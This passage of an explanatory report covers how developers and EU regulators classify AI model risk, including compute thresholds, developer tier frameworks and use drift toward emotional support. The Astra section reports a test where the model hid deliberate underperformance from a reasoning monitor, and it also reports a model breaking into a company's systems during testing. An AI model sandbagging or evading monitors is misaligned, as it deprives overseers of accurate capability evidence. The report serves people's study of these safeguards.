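# How developers rate the risk of general-purpose AI models, how regulators classify them, and what emotional-support use changes

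## What is being classified, and by whom

Risk classification sorts AI models and products by the harm they might do, so that heavier duties apply to the more dangerous ones. Governments and the companies that develop large AI models do most of this sorting. The companies grade their own models under policies they write, mostly by asking what a model could help someone do in the worst case. Governments classify by law and consider more factors, such as how much computing went into a model, what the seller says a product is for, whether it serves a medical purpose, and what kind of conversation it holds.

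General-purpose AI models can perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. This breadth makes them hard to classify. A regulator can test a blood-pressure monitor for its single function, but people use a general assistant for many purposes, including help with loneliness or depression. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes therapy and emotional support from assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as a growing phenomenon, and notes that these products were not designed or approved to replace a mental-health professional.

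Much of the legal vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission calls the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and a package of amendments followed in July 2026.

### Models and systems

A model is the product of training. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the product people use, which contains at least one model, an interface and anything else its maker has added.

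*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between model and system there, following a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. Under its definitions, the system includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation) and any database in which the product looks things up. A small add-on of trained parameters belongs to the model because it changes the numbers the model computes with. EU law draws a similar line. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the AI Act that a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

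A criminal case from Shanghai shows why it matters to distinguish a model from an app built on it. The two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, built it on another company's language model and charged for subscriptions. In September 2025 a district court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. They had argued that the model could already produce sexual content and that the app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at what they had done around the model. They had modified the system prompt, configured the safety constraints and designed how the app interacted with its users. The court took these choices as evidence that they had meant to draw out explicit conversations and keep them going. Sun and colleagues note that nobody had altered the model itself. One conviction under Chinese criminal law does not settle the matter for other countries, but in this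 case the capability came from the model and the app's developers were held responsible for how it was used.

In practice, companies blur the line between model and system. Sun and colleagues document this in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 but has issued "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google kept the name "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers product-level safety filtering. Readers of a developer's risk rating should therefore check whether the developer tested the bare model or the model with its filters and instructions.

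### Providers and deployers

The Act also defines providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The 2026 amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces in full, did not change either definition.

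Under the Act, the company that offers a chat assistant is a provider, and an insurer that gives the assistant to its claims staff is a deployer. A person who uses it privately is neither. This matters for emotional support because most of the conversations that raise concern are private, with no deployer, such as an employer or clinic, between the product and the user. Any duties the Act imposes in those cases fall on providers.

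An AI model and the system built on it may have different providers. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models it runs on, so it is the provider of both. The EU AI Act uses the term "downstream provider" for anyone who builds a model into their own system, whether or not they made the model. AlienChat's developers would have been downstream providers if they had worked in Europe.

### Risk, and the Act's four categories

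The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, but it gives no formula for combining them. The simplest method is to multiply the two, and a pair of invented figures shows how this works and what its limits are.

Suppose that a product with 100 million weekly users exposes each of them, every week, to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. On average it will seriously harm 100 people a week:

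100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100

Suppose that another product carries, each week, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of helping somebody cause a disaster that seriously harms a million people. The average is the same:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100

Hardly anyone would regulate these two products alike. The first harms people steadily, one at a time, and a researcher with access to enough users could measure that harm. The second could cause a disaster that may never have happened before, so its probability is a guess, and the damage may be impossible to undo. Developers' own frameworks lean toward classifying by worst cases, which puts most of the emphasis on the disaster, while a classification built around everyday products tends to address the steady harm first. Both approaches treat risk as a combination of probability and severity, but they weight the two differently.

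The Act sorts AI systems into four categories. Their names vary slightly between official sources (*Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses "limited risk" for the third), but the content is the same. The examples and duties below come from the European Commission's overview and its answers to common questions.

| Category | Examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
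| Prohibited | Social scoring; harmful manipulation; apps that make fake nude images of real people | A ban |
| High-risk | Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit; AI in certain regulated products | Risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and other duties before sale |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, AI social companions, deepfakes | A duty to make clear that a person is dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
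| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | No duties under these categories |

Most AI systems fall in the bottom row. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of them would face no requirements. The high-risk duties will apply from December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A system can also fall into more than one category. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that a chatbot inside a high-risk system has to meet both the transparency duties and the high-risk duties.

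Social companions are in the same row as deepfakes. Some people treat a companion as a friend, but unless something else about the product puts it in a higher category, the rule that applies mainly requires that users know it is a machine, which many already do.

None of the four categories applies to models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, the law regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It classifies the most capable models as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A company that offers an assistant built on its own model can therefore have two legal classifications, one for the assistant and one for the model, and it may also have rated the model under its own policy. The three may differ because they measure different things.

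### Three questions to ask of any classification

A risk classification may apply to a model, a product or a use. Developers assign their tiers to models, or to models with their safeguards. The Act sorts systems into four categories, though a system is often high-risk because of how it is used. The same text-analysis software could be high-risk when an employer buys it to rank applicants and minimal-risk when a shop buys it to sort customer reviews. People who disagree about whether "ChatGPT is high-risk" are often classifying different things.

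**What triggers the class?** There are five main candidates:

- compute, the amount of calculation that went into training;
- capability, or what a model can do when someone tests it;
- stated purpose, or what the provider says the product is for;
- function, or what the product does in a conversation, such as keeping up a relationship with its user;
- observed use, or what people turn out to do with it.

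Compute, capability, stated purpose and observed use differ in how early anyone can know them and in who controls them. A provider can estimate compute before training starts. Measuring capability requires a finished or nearly finished model and a good test. The provider writes the stated purpose and can quickly change it. Use can be observed only after release, and most of the evidence is in the provider's own logs.

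A single rule can combine several triggers. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which is a capability trigger. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which is a compute trigger. Compute is used here as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure.

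Companies classify models under their own voluntary policies. Both companies and authorities play a part in legal classification, because much of it begins as the provider's own assessment.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers assess whether their own systems are intended for a high-risk use, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. The guidelines call this a self-assessment. If a system appears in the Act's list of high-risk uses but the provider believes that it poses no significant risk, the provider must document that view before release, register the system, and give the document to authorities on request, according to the Commission's *Article 6* page. Providers of models also estimate their own training compute, by a method they may choose, and must notify the Commission within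 two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that they will. They can then argue that their model should not be in the class despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can accept or reject that argument, and can also place a model in the class on its own initiative.

Courts rule last, and their interpretation overrides those of developers and regulators. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding by their own terms, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. AlienChat's developers learned how a court viewed their product only after they had been running it for profit.

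Under both EU self-assessment and a voluntary policy, the company that sells a product is the first to classify it. Under a voluntary policy the company also writes the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results, whereas under the Act it applies criteria that a legislature wrote, and an official may ask to see its reasoning.

### An invented assistant

A hypothetical text assistant with 100 million weekly users can serve as an example. Its provider also developed the underlying model and sells the assistant for writing and coding. The website and instructions present those uses, and the safety tests before release covered them along with catastrophic misuse. Some users, however, talk to the assistant every night about their depression and ask whether they should stop taking their medication.

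If only one user in a thousand does this, that is 100,000 people. They would barely show in the provider's usage statistics, since 99.9% of users would be doing something else. But these people with depression, who all regularly confide in the same source, would outnumber the patients of any clinic.

Use drift is a lasting shift of actual use away from the uses for which a provider presented and assessed its product. "Lasting" excludes a user who types about one bad night. "Actual use" means what people do, whatever the terms of service permit. Because drift is measured against the uses the provider presented and assessed, it can have a large effect on people even while writing and coding remain by far the most common uses.

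Two related terms in EU law partly cover use drift. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour a provider could have expected. One user confiding in a system might be an example. Use drift is a pattern across many users over time, which the provider may or may not have been able to foresee. A "substantial modification" is an unplanned change to a system after release that affects its compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. In the invented case, the users and the subjects they discuss have changed, but nobody has changed the system.

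The choice of trigger therefore matters a great deal for this product. The model's training compute and capability stay the same however many people confide in it, and so does its stated purpose unless the provider changes its website. A classification based on any of these will be the same before and after the drift. Observed use has clearly changed. Whether function has changed is arguable, because the assistant still produces text in reply to text, but for some users it now does roughly what a counsellor or a friend does. If the provider noticed this and began to advertise the assistant as someone to talk to at night, the stated purpose would change too and would again match the observed use.

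## How developers rate their own models

The company that trains a general-purpose AI model usually rates its risk long before anyone confides in an assistant built on it. The policies behind these ratings deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's policy has a similar scope and gives existential threats as an example.

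These voluntary policies have begun to overlap with law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (OpenAI, 2026).

### From threat model to signature

Companies use different vocabularies but work in much the same order. OpenAI's framework sets the steps out in detail.

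A developer's rating starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. In one OpenAI threat model, a person with basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to make the catastrophe substantially more likely. For the biological weapon, the model would have to give the novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI sets these thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, and persuasion does not meet all five.

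Nobody can directly test whether a model helps novices make weapons without giving them that help, so evaluators use proxies. OpenAI asks its models about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, because it believes that hands-on troubleshooting is one of the main things holding novices back. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Testers try to get the model's best performance by giving it good tools and the highest settings. Where necessary, they use a version that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

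The automated test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by outside specialists. Test scores inform the decision but don't settle it, and the framework allows "holistic judgment".

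If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

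The company therefore judges both what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. The tier records only the first judgement. A model can be in the highest tier even though its developer considers it safe to release, as happened with Astra.

OpenAI repeats the process for new frontier models and for significant changes in how it deploys existing ones. Its examples of such changes are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its parameters and adding major features; they don't include a change in what people talk to the model about.

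### OpenAI: High and Critical

The current levels come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI applied the definitions below to Astra.

OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. It dropped the earlier Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions.

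| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
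| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A hardened system is one whose makers have added strong defences.

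A High rating requires strong security during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. At this level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

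### Anthropic: from safety levels to arguments

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A level originally described both a model and its safeguards. From October 2024 it described only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which level a model needed. Under the 2025 edition, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

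Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked over more than two years and improve what had not. The company has amended the policy four times since, and version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) has been in force since July 8.

The biggest change is in what Anthropic promises to do alone. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. In the new policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but it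 removes a constraint at the point where it would restrict the company most, and competitors can make the same argument about Anthropic.

Anthropic has kept the ASLs only as names for protections already in place. ASL-3, for example, includes automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model. For more capable models, the policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, instead of prescribing a list of controls. Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid, but it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

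The policy has four thresholds. An AI system crosses one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage;
- replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to create a new weapon of this kind;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets;
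- fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, which Anthropic for now measures only in AI research.

The sabotage threshold depends partly on use. A model with moderate abilities can cross it if an AI company or a government relies on it enough. Anthropic labels the whole column "capability or usage threshold", so a developer's scheme can account for how people use a model, though the uses Anthropic considers are inside powerful institutions.

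Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months, and adds separate analyses when a new model is significantly more capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether to proceed with development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

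### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They describe capabilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. The company designs its evaluations to detect early when a model is approaching a level, and then assesses more fully whether the risk is acceptable. When a model reaches a level, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that its safeguards are adequate. A governance body within Google must accept this case before the model's general release.

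In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions of its capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a level. One level covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its own framework. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated April 17, 2026, added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

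Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) had three levels and used some of OpenAI's terms differently. A model was "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and Meta would then stop developing it. A "high" model gave significant help without making the scenario possible, and Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk to "moderate". Under OpenAI's framework, a model stays High after the company adds safeguards, but OpenAI can release it, so millions of people may be using a High model.

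xAI took another approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. For malicious use, its main test was how the finished system behaved: the system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. This measures safeguards as much as ability. A very capable model with effective refusals would pass.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a scheme in 2025 that sorts models by risk into green, yellow and red zones, separated by a yellow line and a red line. Routine deployment and monitoring are enough for models in the green zone. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory applied the scheme to other developers' models as well as its own. It found none in the red zone,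 but put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

### Why a developer may rate a model on suspicion

A single success can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a current web browser without help. Failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have used the wrong tools, stopped too early or written poor instructions, and an attacker with more time might do better. To rule out a capability, a developer needs good reason to believe that no realistic attacker could get the model to use it.

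A developer that says "we cannot rule it out" has enough evidence to doubt that the model is below the threshold, but not enough to conclude that it is above. The developer can wait for better tests or apply the stronger safeguards immediately.

A simple inequality explains why it might not wait. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *C* the cost of the stronger safeguards, and *H* the harm that they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth applying when

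*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm a model could do is a hundred times greater than the loss from restricting it, a probability of harm above 1% is enough to justify the restriction. The developers' policies contain no such formula, and nobody knows the probability or size of the harm precisely. Restrictions also deprive biologists and security researchers of help with legitimate work. But if thousands of people could die, it would be strange to insist on proof before restricting a model.

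In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

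OpenAI's rating of Astra in biology is an example of a precautionary tier. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model's results on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
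| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the tacit-knowledge one only because of the adjustment, which raised its score on the 60-question test from 63.33% (38 questions) to 90% (54 questions). OpenAI therefore gave the model credit for 16 questions that it had not fully answered. This is the cautious choice, since a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. It rated Astra High as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies with real people might still change that rating.

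A low score is even weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it underperforms of its own accord.

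### The Astra rating

OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and then found that it was. On August 6, 2026, staff concluded that they could not rule out the Critical level, and the company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had received a warning about such capabilities shortly before, when another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

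Even this provisional finding had consequences, because the framework requires OpenAI to begin work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also add protection during development if it forecasts that the model will reach Critical. The company paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its use as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

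OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final designation on September 1, rating Astra Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Most of the evidence was now of a kind that a single success can provide. OpenAI's experts had given Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. The system card reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections. They asked Astra to attack the official release instead, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

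Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in a browser component. In at least one case, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

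Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, which is some evidence against the rating. Astra did solve 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes attacks on two in its own trials, a browser and an operating system, and Astra's successes in Irregular's tests included flaws in phones and cloud databases. Whether these amount to "many" is a matter of judgement, but the rating seems reasonable given two working attacks on defended software.

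The designation triggered the strictest rule, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But development as a whole never stopped. On the day it announced the rating, OpenAI also said it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It had already paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger training runs for longer, but it restarted a large run on August 28, four days before the designation.

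The framework arguably worked as intended here, since OpenAI prepared the safeguards before it was sure it needed them. But the case also shows how much the rule lets the company decide. Version 2 sets out what safeguards must achieve at High but leaves the Critical standard for later. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August, and the September system card used the old definitions. Within a few weeks, OpenAI had in effect both set the standard and decided that Astra met it.

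OpenAI released the model to the public on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Because of the rating, OpenAI had tightened the limits on what most users could do with it. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks in a test of writing demonstration attacks. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted security workers, completed 92%. OpenAI also added a monitor that can stop the model when it appears to be acting without authorisation.

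The framework did not require OpenAI to keep a Critical model from the public or to get anyone else's approval. Each rating also covers only one area of one model. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the same family, are High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement. A product that switches between these models therefore has no single developer rating.

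### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on its models' risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

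Under Anthropic's policy, a company crosses the automated-research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the acceleration.

Dramatic acceleration means at least double the normal rate of progress, which is a stricter condition than it may sound. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing as the year before, and that better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold improvement:

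3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because each year multiplies the last, the result is

9 × 9 = 81

and not 18. Anthropic compares the new rate both with what it would have expected and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed significantly to research. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for much of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady rate would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

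The November statement was a forecast, because Anthropic was partly judging models that nobody could test yet. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, it was uncertain about an existing model that it could keep testing. A company has good reason to rate risk by forecast, because if progress is about to speed up, measurements may come too late for it to prepare. However, a forecast gives outsiders little to check.

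Under the policy, a model that crosses this threshold is "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must give an almost complete version to at least one outside reviewer, who is free to publish criticism. The wording is awkward for a forecast, because the threshold can describe the company's rate of progress, while "highly capable" describes a particular model. It is not obvious that models already in use qualify because of what their successors may do.

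A highly capable model can also require Anthropic to delay development in two situations. First, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, Anthropic may have strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. It must then match their safety measures or delay until it does. Neither duty applies if even one competitor that cannot make the argument will soon have such a model.

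At this threshold, Anthropic also plans to research much stronger security, keep complete logs of its important AI development work and test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends protection against the best-resourced attackers, including states, only as an industry-wide goal. Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, withdraw a model or adopt a higher ASL, though the policy allows it to pause whenever it thinks best.

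Two months earlier OpenAI had placed Astra below High for self-improvement. In one of the tests behind that rating, the model solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI was rating how much a finished model could help its researchers, while Anthropic was rating how fast it expected the whole company to progress, so the two ratings don't show that Anthropic's models were better at AI research.

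## Systemic risk: how regulators classify the models themselves

The EU's systemic-risk class for general-purpose models has no levels. A model in the class that its developer rates Critical has the same legal status as one that barely qualifies.

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Damage to many people's mental health could count as harm to public health. It is harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since a less capable chatbot may keep a lonely person talking as well as the most advanced one.

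"High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

### A compute estimate

A common rule of thumb for the training compute of a language model is

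operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

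This is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. The provider would know this in advance, because it chooses the model's size and the amount of data before training starts. The European Commission expects providers to make the estimate before a large training run begins, so the two-week period for notification can start before training does.

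The same rule reproduces an example from the Commission's guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. This is below the lower threshold of 10^23, above which the Commission will usually treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. In another example, the Commission estimates compute from hardware use, putting 370,000 hours on H100 chips at 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion per second for each chip. An official who knows a company's electricity and chip use, but nothing about the design of its model, could roughly check the model's training compute this way.

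The total includes the operations used in the final training run, in fine-tuning, and in other work that improves the model before release. If providers train the model on text that another model generated and that is not publicly available, they must also count the operations used to generate that text, but not those used to train the other model.

This last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose that the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller one. Writing takes only about two operations per parameter for each token:

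2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23

The smaller model has 30 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens in all:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

Together these come to 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold. The smaller model may have learned a good deal from the larger one, but the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model do not count toward the smaller model's total.

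### What counts as one model

EU law treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model. According to the European Commission, this includes later versions, even if the provider sells them under new names. A developer may still rate these versions separately under its own policy.

The rule also affects when the duties begin. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2, 2025. A product released today may still qualify for this grace period if it comes from an older training run.

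A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that fine-tuned it to talk like a counsellor would normally use a tiny fraction of that amount. The start-up would be the provider of its own AI system, but the original developer would keep the duties for the model.

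### Why compute is a weakening proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's research centre, explains why regulators chose training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and outsiders can check a compute figure without seeing the provider's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall mostly on companies with the money to comply. The study concludes that compute is still the best measure available before release, but that its link to capability has weakened.

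One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model as able as the one in the example would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year, and after two years it would need

3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 9 = 4 × 10^24

The third model could do everything the first could, but the Act would no longer presume that it belonged in the class.

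Developers have also moved some computation out of training. Many models now answer better when they spend longer on a question, which takes compute with each use but adds nothing to the training total. Erben and colleagues mention this along with synthetic data and frequent updates, which make it hard to tell a new model from a new version of an existing one.

Whether it is a mistake to exclude the third model depends on what the class is for. The legal definition covers models that match the most advanced ones, and after two years of rapid progress the third model may be well behind them. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute in a similarly relative way, to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. But a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so after somebody releases a better one. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the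 tools of 2021, so it does not move as other models improve.

The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology. The text still set it at 10^25 as of July 27, 2026. The threshold would need frequent adjustment in both directions to track a relative class, because growing budgets push more models over a fixed number while better methods let capable models stay under it.

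### Designation by the Commission

The Commission's power to designate models is meant for models that the compute threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that did not meet until 2026. Providers of models trained with less than 10^25 operations of compute do not have to notify the Commission or follow the stricter rules unless it designates their models.

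Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's page, has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
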